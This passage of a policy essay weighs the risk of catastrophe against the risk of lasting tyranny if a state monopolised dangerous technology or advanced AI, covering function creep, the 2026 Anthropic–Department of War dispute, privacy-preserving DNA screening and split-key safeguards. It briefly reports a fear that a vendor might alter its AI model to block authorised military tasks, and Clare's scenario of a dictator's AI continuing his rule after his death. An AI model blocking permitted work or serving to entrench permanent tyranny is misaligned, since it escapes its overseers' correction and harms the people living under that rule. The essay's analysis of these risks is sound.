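Function creep is the spread of a power or data system beyond its original purpose, and it can happen without malicious intent. In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and wearable token that recorded who had been near whom so that officials could trace Covid-19 infections. A minister promised that the data was only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could also demand it under existing law, and had already done so in a murder investigation. After public anger, parliament limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime.

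The case is instructive because officials built the system to prevent deaths and probably meant what they said. Once the data existed, reusing it took almost no effort, and refusing to look at evidence about a murder would have seemed perverse. The same reasoning can then justify using the data for the next most serious crime. Singapore's law set a definite limit on how the data could be used, but it allowed more uses than officials had originally promised.

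The use of Section 702 has widened too. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, as saying that the law began as a temporary counterterrorism measure and that agencies now use it against drugs and hacking, and for domestic surveillance. Fighting drug smugglers and hackers may be a good use of it, but people who judge a proposed power by its original purpose will underestimate what they are agreeing to.

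### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over who should set the limits on military AI. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In January it asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

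In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, he wrote, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) added that private companies should leave operational decisions entirely to the military.

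The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier that could refuse lawful orders. Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He argues that a company that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical tool creates uncertainty in military operations.

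On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Amodei said the government had previously used this label only for foreign adversaries.

The strongest argument for the department concerns democracy. In an essay republished by Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes the analyst Ben Thompson, who points out that Amodei answers to no voters, whereas the department answers to an elected president. Smith adds that a state must hold a monopoly on force. If AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, as Amodei himself expects, no government can be expected to leave it under a private company's control.

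Smith also quotes Dean Ball, who agrees that private firms probably should not set such policies for the military. Ball thinks the proper response was to cancel the contract. In his view, threatening to ruin a company for refusing the government's terms puts everyone's property at risk.

Thompson's argument is persuasive about ordinary military policy, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. It is weaker for domestic surveillance, because a government could use surveillance to weaken the opposition that voters would need to replace it. A company's refusal is still unreliable protection, because a competitor may accept the contract, and OpenAI quickly signed one. Its employee Boaz Barak wrote in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that the agreement also rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of purchased data, and the use of OpenAI's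 models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. If so, the department could accept both limits in some form, and the dispute was mostly about who would interpret and enforce them.

The courts have disagreed, partly because the government relied on two different laws. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising its position.

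In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the designation and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges held that the law in that case concerned "what Anthropic does, not why", and that the department reasonably feared the company might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. The decision lets the department bar Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it, but not from the whole government.

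On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before formally making it and found the reasons afterwards. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it.

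Whether the designation was an abuse of power is therefore unsettled. A monopoly would make such disputes more serious. Anthropic lost a customer but could still sell Claude to the public. If only licensed companies could hold advanced AI, a government could close a company by withdrawing its licence.

### How often would a stronger system be abused?

These cases show that officials in a democracy abuse such powers and that others sometimes stop them, but not how often abuse would happen under a much stronger system. The NSA is thought to have had roughly 35,000 employees, so 12 confirmed cases in just over ten years is about one for every 31,000 years of work. At that rate, a country of 300 million people with one monitoring officer for every 1,000 inhabitants would have about ten cases a year. But if the NSA caught only one offender in a hundred, the true figure would be about 1,000 a year.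 Nobody knows what share it caught, and monitoring officers would have far more to look at than NSA analysts did.

Comparing countries is also hard, because some expose more of their abuses than others. If a democracy had ten serious abuses a year and half became public, while a dictatorship had 100 and 2 per cent became public, a historian would count five in the democracy and two in the dictatorship. Most well-documented cases come from the United States and a few similar countries because reporters, courts and legislatures there can force officials to hand over documents. Evidence from autocracies such as East Germany often became available only after the regime fell.

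Most of these abuses also required no monopoly, so they belong to the default. The FBI persecuted King with ordinary microphones, and Section 702 would exist whether or not the state controlled DNA synthesis. The Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy and the pursuit of Butler are more direct evidence against a monopoly, because both came from controlling a dangerous technology.

A monopoly with ubiquitous surveillance could make abuse more harmful by making it harder to expose. The burglars in Media escaped a search by about 200 FBI agents, and most stayed anonymous until 2014. If they had been wearing cameras around their necks, the FBI would probably have arrested them before they mailed the files.

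## Can the same protection be had with less power to abuse?

Past abuses were possible largely because whoever ran a surveillance system could look up almost anything in it, usually in secret. Engineers and lawyers have proposed ways to remove that ability and keep the protection. Others would rather make attacks less deadly, so that the state has less reason to watch anyone.

### Structured transparency

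Bostrom suggests that a government could make a surveillance system safer through structured transparency, which means designing it so that each party learns only what its authorised purpose requires. He adds that the system should need permission from several independent parties before it operates. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns that a bag is safe and nothing else about its contents.

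Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts and illustrate each with a letter.

| Part | Meaning | Example in a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work out more than the sender meant to reveal | Leaving sensitive details out |
| Input verification | The recipient can check who supplied the information | The signature |
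| Output verification | The recipient can check that nobody tampered with it | A wax seal |
| Flow governance | Only the right people can change how the information flows | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows |

They think that cryptography can do much of this, but that no technique can fully prevent copying. Once an official has legitimately seen a name, only the law stops him from passing it on.

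### Screening DNA orders without reading them

The best working example is SecureDNA, a free system that Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe. Companies that make DNA need to know whether an order contains a dangerous sequence. Customers want to keep their orders secret from competitors, and a published list of the worst sequences would help attackers. The system therefore compares the order with the list without showing either to the other side:

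1. The company's software cuts the order into short pieces and disguises each with a random number.
2. It sends the disguised pieces to several servers, each of which holds one share of a secret key. The servers use their shares to scramble the pieces, without learning what they are.
3. The company's software removes the random number, which leaves a code. The same piece of DNA always gives the same code.
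4. A database compares these codes with those of dangerous sequences, which the same key has scrambled.
5. The company receives an answer (accept, alert or deny) and a signed, dated record of the check.

The system splits the key using secret sharing, a method that dates from 1979. Suppose the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each server holds one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so two servers' points give no information about the key. In Baum and colleagues' example, any three of five servers can do the scrambling. The system also replaces the points regularly, so a thief would have to break into three servers between replacements.

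In a test on more than 67 million base pairs of real orders from the United States, Europe and China, over 99 per cent of sequences passed. The system denied 0.41 per cent of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. This is good evidence that such screening rarely troubles innocent customers, but the test was not designed to measure how many dangerous orders would get through. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that everyone still has to trust one foundation, the main weakness it identified has since been fixed, and laboratories that do not screen remain a gap.

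The hidden list is a political weakness too. By design, nobody needs to know all of it, so outsiders can't easily check what someone has added. This matters little for DNA but a great deal if the same method searches people's messages or photographs. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would have matched photographs on iPhones against a hidden list of known images of child abuse. Critics objected that governments could demand that Apple add other images, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

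### Releasing a name by joint consent

A state that wanted to investigate suspicious DNA orders could also keep the customer's name encrypted until several independent bodies agree to release it. Suppose that a court, a parliamentary committee, a health regulator, a scientific academy and a privacy commissioner each hold one share of the key. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that each independently approves 95 per cent of justified requests and 10 per cent of improper ones.

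| Approvals needed | Improper requests that succeed | Justified requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Over 99.99% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 77% |

Requiring approval from three of five bodies stops nearly all improper requests and almost no justified ones. It protects people from a rogue official, a corrupt agency or a hacker who has stolen one share. But this depends on the bodies being independent. If a president appoints three of the five and they do as he asks, every improper request succeeds.

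Wrongly refusing even a small share of justified requests would be too dangerous for some threats. With three approvals, the bodies wrongly refuse about one justified request in 860, whereas against an easy weapon the state could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. DNA screening avoids this problem because the company can refuse the order before anyone else learns the customer's name, so the five bodies can take a week to decide. Officers running a High-tech Panopticon could not wait that long, because to stop a man assembling a bomb in his kitchen they need to know immediately where he is. The system would therefore need an emergency exception, which officials could also use when they expected a refusal.

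The same idea can work for records of ordinary life. FBI agents hunting a pair of bank robbers in 2010 collected about 150,000 phone numbers from phone masts near the robberies, to find the few phones that had been near several of the robberies. In 2014 the computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum designed a method that keeps the numbers encrypted, requires several agencies to take part and reveals only the numbers that appear on every list. With this method, the FBI would still have caught the robbers, without learning the bystanders' numbers.

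### A panel of 100 citizens

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that ordinary people could do some of the monitoring. When the software flagged something suspicious, the system would remove identifying details from the video and send it to 100 randomly chosen citizens. If at least ten of them thought it needed investigation, the authorities would receive the version that identifies the person. An officer who wanted to harass a critic would then need at least ten strangers to call for an investigation without knowing whom they were watching.

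The panel protects people from officials better than from the prejudices of other citizens. If each viewer has a 5 per cent chance of finding an innocent video suspicious, the panel will forward about 3 per cent of such videos. If the chance is 15 per cent, it will forward 94 per cent. So if, for example, only 15 per cent of the population were prejudiced against a religious minority's prayers, the panel could forward nearly every flagged video of those prayers to the police.

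Panels would also miss attacks that laypeople can't recognise. If only one viewer in 20 can tell dangerous laboratory work from harmless work, about 97 per cent of the dangerous videos will go no further. Raising the threshold would reduce the effect of prejudice but make panels miss more of these attacks.

### Logs, expiry dates and courts

An audit log records who looked at what. In a well-designed log, each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone with an outside copy can detect a later deletion. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose companies that issue false identity certificates for websites. Logs are a good defence against individual snoopers, such as the NSA employees who spied on their partners, but not against abuse that their superiors have approved. A log also can't record searches of a copy that someone has taken elsewhere.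 Barez and colleagues want AI systems to attach a mathematical proof to every decision, so that journalists and campaigners could check whether the operators followed the rules. They list this as an unsolved problem because existing methods are brittle.

Expiry dates work against function creep and political inertia, since a power lapses unless legislators vote to keep it. The US government once used a section of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress let that section lapse in March 2020. But a frightened legislature can keep renewing a power. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. When it ended in 2017, a new law made several of the emergency powers permanent. An expiry date also ends only the legal permission for surveillance and leaves the cameras in place.

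Courts can protect one unpopular person from a government that most voters support. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system that combined Dutch government records to predict who might commit welfare fraud, partly because nobody outside could check how it worked. By then SyRI had been authorized by law for more than five years. Courts are weaker when they meet in secret and hear only the government's side. The US surveillance court rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, though that count excludes applications that the government changed or withdrew after judges objected.

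### Watching the officials in return

David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that citizens should insist on being able to watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watch them, because he expected cameras to become so small and cheap that nobody could keep them out of public life. Under his proposal, people could look into the police station through the same network that the police use to watch the street.

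This works best against abuses that depend on secrecy. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident during an arrest. A 17-year-old bystander, Darnella Frazier, had filmed an officer kneeling on his neck, and the officer went to prison for murder.

The security expert Bruce Schneier replied to Brin in 2008 that information is more useful to people who already have power. A policeman who learns your secrets can arrest you, but you can't arrest him. Frazier's video mattered because prosecutors and a jury acted on it. Reciprocal watching is therefore much less able to replace a broken legal system than to help a working one. Officials would also have good reasons to exempt themselves, such as keeping attackers from seeing how they look for pathogens, and they could stretch these exemptions to cover embarrassing conduct.

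A commenter on *The Case for Tyranny* goes further, arguing that radical transparency suits human nature because hunter-gatherers had no privacy for hundreds of thousands of years and did not live under tyranny. But members of a small band could all watch each other, had fairly equal power and could often leave for another band. A citizen under a national surveillance system has none of these protections.

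### What stops a government from changing the rules?

Most of these safeguards control who may use the recordings but leave the cameras and microphones in place, so a later government could keep the equipment and change the rules. Preventing this is the problem of flow governance, the fifth and hardest part of structured transparency.

One answer is to write the limits into a constitution. This delays a government with a small majority, but a government with a large one can amend the constitution or appoint judges who will reinterpret it.

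Another option is to give some of the key shares to bodies in other countries, which a government can't dismiss. This protects recordings that are already encrypted, especially if the foreign bodies destroy their shares when they see a coup, but the government can still order the devices to send a second copy of future recordings somewhere else.

The surveillance in a High-tech Panopticon could also expose split keys. Bostrom points out that the authorities there would not need to break codes, because they could see everything people type. The keyholders would wear tags too, so anyone who got access to the raw video could watch them enter their passwords. Exempting keyholders from wearing tags would solve this, but then the state would have to trust them not to plan an attack.

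Building the limits into hardware is more promising. A single update could remove software limits from 300 million tags overnight. Removing physical limits would mean replacing all the tags, which would take two and a half years if factories could make ten million a month. Everybody would notice, and the opposition would have time to organise. The strongest version is equipment that could never collect anything beyond what its purpose requires, such as a DNA screening server.

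Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building a surveillance system that does its job well and is "somewhat resistant" to other uses. But he warns that people could subvert the project while building it, and that design flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation. He adds that even a perfect system might inspire other governments to build versions without the safeguards.

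### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration tried split keys in 1993, when it announced the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed the chip to encrypt phone calls while letting police listen with legal authority. Each chip had its own key, which the government divided between two agencies, and investigators needed both halves. The chip attached a data field to every call so that police could identify which key to request.

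In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the receiving chip checked this field with a code of only 16 bits. There are just 65,536 such codes, so a user's computer could try false fields until the chip accepted one, usually within an hour. Criminals could therefore use the government's own chip to make securely encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt.

The chip had already met strong public opposition. Both agencies were in the executive branch, one in the Treasury and the other in the Commerce Department, so the president had authority over both halves of every key. The algorithm was secret, so independent experts could not check it thoroughly. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone when the US government held its keys, and free encryption software was already spreading. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

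Hardly anyone used the chip, so we can't tell whether officials would have abused it. The case is better evidence that protected access is hard to engineer and that people won't trust it when the bodies meant to be independent are not. A compulsory system would still need secure engineering, even though it would not need to attract customers.

### What exists and what is only a proposal

A monopoly on advanced AI would need inspectors who can check what a data centre is doing without reading its users' conversations or copying its models. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applied the five-part scheme to this kind of problem. Parts of the technology are now on sale, including processors that can encrypt data while working on it and prove to an outsider which software they are running. Since 2024 Apple has used a related design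 for some AI requests, which an iPhone sends only to a server whose software appears in a public log.

These proofs are weakest against whoever has physical access to the computers. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors by attaching equipment worth less than $1,000 to the computers' memory, which let them forge the proofs. The attack can't be done remotely, but a government could carry it out in a data centre it runs.

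Inspecting AI under an international agreement is further away. In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to do it, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. They concluded that the approach was promising but that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested. They also warned that verification would need its own safeguards against abuse.

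Independent vetoes are mostly proposals too. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose that universities and funders create committees that could block the transfer or use of AI research for weapons or abusive surveillance. People from the communities under surveillance would have the same voting power as technical experts. The committees could act only on predefined grounds, and researchers could appeal. In the paper's mathematical model, responsibility is spread over a chain of six institutions, and only about 13 per cent of it is enforceable without a veto. The model assumes that a veto makes all of it enforceable.

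The precedents for such committees are mixed. Ethics boards can stop a medical experiment. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect and report, but it couldn't stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors in 2002 or testing a bomb in 2006. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors might capture the committees.

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested that large AI computers contain a chip that stops them unless three international bodies all sign a permission each week. Each permission would cover every machine in the world, so the bodies could pause all of them but could not switch off only a critic's. An ordinary licensing authority cannot promise that it won't license selectively.

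| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Private screening of DNA orders | In operation since 2022, voluntary |
| Public logs that reveal false website certificates | In everyday use |
| Processors that prove which software they run | On sale, but vulnerable to their owners |
| Phone searches that need several agencies' consent | Research design |
| Verification of AI agreements | Partly designed, largely unbuilt |
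| Citizen panels, AI research vetoes and weekly permissions | Proposals |

### Targeted control or watching everyone

A monopoly that watches only a bottleneck needs fewer of these safeguards, because it collects less that officials could misuse.

| | Targeted control | Ubiquitous surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | Buyers, licensed staff and facilities | Everyone |
| What a hostile government would inherit | Lists of specialists and their orders | Everyone's movements, friends and conversations |
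| What it would need to do to find protesters | Build another system | Change the search |
| Main way for an attacker to escape | Find a source outside the controls | Look innocent or prepare quickly |

Targeted control can also give governments time to prepare better protection. Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies will at first need special equipment and training, so for several years only people in a particular kind of laboratory could use them. Carefully screening applicants for jobs in those laboratories would then cut the risk substantially. He also mentions barring people from dangerous equipment on weak suspicion, as a milder alternative to locking them up.

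A commenter on *The Case for Tyranny* would leave much of the checking to companies. He argues that manufacturers would quickly create excellent background checks if they were liable for what customers did with their products. This would keep information out of the government's hands, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Liability beyond a company's total assets would not make it more careful, so the state would have to set minimum standards or require insurance.

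Governments have not yet tried targeted control very hard. American DNA screening is "largely an honor system", according to Gammack's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, wants compulsory rules because a provider that skips screening can win the customers that careful providers turn away. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the new federal policy applies only to government-funded science. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

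National rules could have effects abroad. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that even without a treaty, foreign companies might adopt screening to keep selling to American customers. She also names regulatory capture as a risk.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80 per cent of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both figures applied to orders, screening would catch about 72 per cent of dangerous ones. That would be a valuable layer of defence while biological weapons remain difficult to make, but it would be hopeless on its own if they became easy to make.

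### Favouring defence

The state needs less surveillance if attacks do less damage. One way to reduce the damage is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. Buterin popularised a similar programme in 2023 under the name "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He prefers defences that do not require anyone to decide who is dangerous.

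Cleaning indoor air is a good example. Filters and suitable ultraviolet lamps remove or kill airborne germs without anyone knowing in advance which germ an attacker will choose, and they collect no information about the people in the room. During a 1941 measles outbreak in Philadelphia, about 13 per cent of susceptible pupils caught the disease in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps, compared with about 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later trials elsewhere were less successful, partly because children infected each other on school buses, so cleaning the air in a few buildings is not enough.

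Vaccines protect people everywhere, but they take time to develop and test. One study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* estimated that Covid vaccines prevented 14 million deaths from the disease in their first year of use. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Britain didn't give the first fully tested and authorised Pfizer–BioNTech dose until 8 December, by which time over a million people had died of Covid.

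Filtration and vaccines work better together. Suppose doctors discover an outbreak when 1,000 people are infected, and a vaccine takes 100 days. If infections double every four days, they can double 25 times before the vaccine is ready, enough to infect the whole world. If clean air and masks slow the doubling time to 20 days, infections double only five times, to about 32,000.

AEI's *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025) uses the Covid vaccines to argue that free societies should rely on resilience and adaptation instead of control. It notes that private companies developed the vaccines in competitive markets, while China suppressed early information about the outbreak. The essay is right about the value of open information, but governments paid for much of the underlying research and promised to buy the doses. It also counts the attacks in Boston and Paris as proof that mass surveillance fails.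 We can't judge surveillance from its failures alone, because plots that the police stop may never become public.

Repairing software flaws reduces the damage from computer attacks. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $150 per task. But a repair helps only if people install it. The WannaCry attack disabled computers in British hospitals in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Attackers can use the same AI tools to find flaws.

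### Is defence a losing game?

Huemer argues in *The Case for Tyranny* that defence generally loses because destroying things is easier and cheaper than protecting them. He gives the example of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, who told the Soviet Union in the 1960s that if it built a defence against missiles, the United States would build more missiles, which cost less than the means of stopping them. Huemer is right about the costs but wrong that the Soviets gave up the idea, since they kept a small system around Moscow.

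Encryption, by contrast, greatly favours the defender, because each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. Someone who tried a trillion trillion keys a second would need about 11 million years to try every 128-bit key. Vaccination also worked, eradicating smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. But a clever attacker might study a vaccine and respond to it, which the smallpox virus could not do.

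Other cases are mixed. Reinforced cockpit doors made it much harder to repeat the hijackings of September 2001, but in March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people aboard. In April 2024 Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of the more than 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched, using interceptors that often cost far more than the weapons they destroyed.

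Huemer's example also involves two superpowers with similar budgets, whereas a monopoly is meant to stop individuals. If defence costs 1,000 times as much as attack, a superpower can bankrupt its rival by building more missiles. At the same ratio, defending against a man with $10,000 costs $10 million, which any rich state can afford. But if he can choose among 10,000 targets that each need separate protection, the cost rises to $100 billion. Defence is therefore more promising where one measure protects everyone, as a vaccine does, than where every building needs its own.

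A partial defence can still greatly reduce the need for surveillance. If two independent layers of defence each stop 90 per cent of attacks, only one in 100 gets through. The state could then miss a hundred times as many attempts for the same risk, though keeping misses even that low would be hard if the weapon were easy to make.

### When neither approach works

Targeted control fails if the ingredients are already everywhere when somebody discovers the dangerous use, like the glass and batteries in the "easy nukes" thought experiment. A defence might still help in that case if one is possible, but nobody knows how to protect a city from a nuclear bomb that goes off inside it.

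Speed can defeat both approaches. In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes, faster than anyone could have responded, though a patch had been available for six months. There may also be little warning before an attack. Bostrom imagines a blogger who explains how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving governments hours or days to react. They could not set up licensing or develop a vaccine in that time. Surveillance would help only if it already existed and the attack took long enough to prepare.

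Huemer's best objection to both approaches is that attackers may use methods nobody foresaw. Broad defences partly answer this, since filters work against airborne germs that nobody has thought of yet, and food stores help after many kinds of disaster. But a broad defence covers only a class of attacks, and an attacker who knows about the filters can choose something that does not travel through the air. Software that monitors everybody has a similar weakness, because somebody has to define dangerous acts for it or train it to recognise them.

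## How can the two risks be weighed against each other?

No safeguard removes either risk completely, so anyone deciding on a monopoly has to compare them. A simple rule counts only catastrophe and lasting tyranny. The monopoly is better than the default if

F × C > R × T

where F is the fall in the chance of catastrophe, C is how bad a catastrophe would be, R is the rise in the chance of lasting tyranny and T is how bad that tyranny would be. The rule ignores the cost of the equipment, the research that never happens and any abuse that falls short of tyranny. It also ignores the ordinary crimes that surveillance would prevent.

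Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monopoly cuts the chance of catastrophe over the next century from 2 to 0.5 per cent, while its surveillance adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of lasting tyranny. F and R are then both 1.5 percentage points, so the monopoly is the better choice only if tyranny would be less bad than catastrophe.

### Catastrophes that bring tyranny

A catastrophe could itself produce a tyranny. Bostrom expects that after an easily made weapon had ruined a few major cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. A government with that kind of support might never give up the powers it gained.

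Suppose half of all catastrophes would lead to lasting tyranny. Preventing 1.5 points of catastrophe then also prevents 0.75 points of tyranny, and the net rise is only 0.75 points. The monopoly now wins if tyranny is less than twice as bad as catastrophe. (C has to cover only the deaths and destruction here, or the tyranny would count twice.)

| Share of catastrophes that would bring tyranny | Net rise in tyranny risk | The monopoly wins if tyranny is |
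|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 points | Less bad than catastrophe |
| A quarter | 1.125 points | Less than 1.33 times as bad |
| Half | 0.75 points | Less than twice as bad |
| Three quarters | 0.375 points | Less than four times as bad |
| All | None | Any amount worse |

Nobody knows the true share, and the historical evidence is mixed. The First World War helped bring the Bolsheviks to power in Russia, while the Second ended with new democracies in West Germany, Italy and Japan. But foreign armies occupied all three countries, and after a worldwide catastrophe there might be no intact democracy left to help.

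### Published estimates of lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known estimate in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He admits in the same passage, which he quotes in a post for Econlib (2008), that the figure involves guesswork.

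Caplan based his estimate on how earlier regimes ended. He noted in Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long, and that both the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He therefore worried most about anything that would let a regime survive its leader's death, and about a world government, which would leave its subjects no freer country to compare with their own. In the chapter, his estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the thousand years, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one.

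*Stable totalitarianism*, which Stephen Clare wrote for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2024, gives a later estimate of about 0.3 per cent over roughly the next century. Clare multiplies three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that some leader or group then attempts it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. Caplan's figure, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5 per cent per century. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Clare's also counts a regime that entrenches itself in one large country.

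*David Althaus's Shortform* quotes Clare's estimate as about 1 in 30,000, a hundredth of its current value. The difference may come from an error that was later corrected, since the three guesses multiply to 0.003, and reading that as 0.003 per cent gives roughly 1 in 30,000. Althaus thinks the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will permanently control a substantial part of humanity's future may be over 1 per cent. Clare expects other countries to resist such a regime, but Althaus points out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War.

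These figures all rest on guesses, because there has never been a world government and there have been only a few totalitarian states, all of them without advanced AI. As the psychologist Steven Pinker says in a passage quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, we can't replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. The results are very sensitive to these guesses. If each of Clare's three numbers could be half or twice as large, the answer could range from 0.04 to 2.5 per cent.

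The estimates also can't be used directly as R, because they give the chance of lasting tyranny, while R is the change in that chance if a government adopts a monopoly. Clare's calculation can still help, because a monopoly might change some of its terms. Ubiquitous surveillance is part of the technology a permanent ruler would need, and it would also make resistance harder. The next table shows how Clare's estimate would change if the monopoly made it certain that permanent rule is possible, doubled the chance that an attempt succeeds, or did both. The last column keeps the invented 1.5-point fall in the chance of catastrophe.

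| Effect of the monopoly | Chance of lasting tyranny | Rise | The monopoly wins if tyranny is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | None | Any amount worse |
| Success becomes twice as likely | 0.6% | 0.3 points | Less than 4.8 times as bad |
| Permanent rule becomes certainly possible | 1.25% | 0.9 points | Less than 1.6 times as bad |
| Both | 2.5% | 2.2 points | Less than 0.7 times as bad |

So even someone who accepts Clare's low estimate could reject the monopoly if they think it would both supply the missing technology and weaken the resistance.

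### Why permanence matters more than severity

The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, and few governments have been more murderous. Vietnam invaded and overthrew them in January 1979. Cambodia now has about twice as many people as before they took power, and later generations have not had to live under the same regime.

There is a limit to how cruel a government can be in a single year, but it may be able to last indefinitely. Suppose there are 30 tyrannies, of which 29 last 20 years each and one lasts 1,000. The long one accounts for more years of oppression than all the others together (1,000 against 580). A 20-year regime would have to be 50 times as cruel to do as much harm as the 1,000-year one. A small chance of permanent tyranny can therefore matter more than a much larger chance of a temporary one.

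According to Clare, external enemies, internal resistance and the death of leaders have ended every totalitarian regime that has fallen. He thinks advanced AI could counter all three. It could give one state an overwhelming military lead and help it detect opponents, and a dictator could leave an AI in charge after his death with instructions to pursue the same goals. 80,000 Hours calls life under such a regime a fate as bad as extinction, or even worse. Its earlier profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, links this outcome to the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an unrecoverable dystopia.

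Catastrophes also differ in how long their effects last. Unlike extinction, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, would leave billions of survivors who could rebuild. The comparison between the two risks therefore depends on which outcome would be permanent.

| | Tyranny eventually ends | Tyranny is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity recovers from the catastrophe** | Compare the deaths with the years of oppression | Strong case against the monopoly |
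| **The catastrophe causes extinction** | Strong case for the monopoly | The probabilities largely decide |

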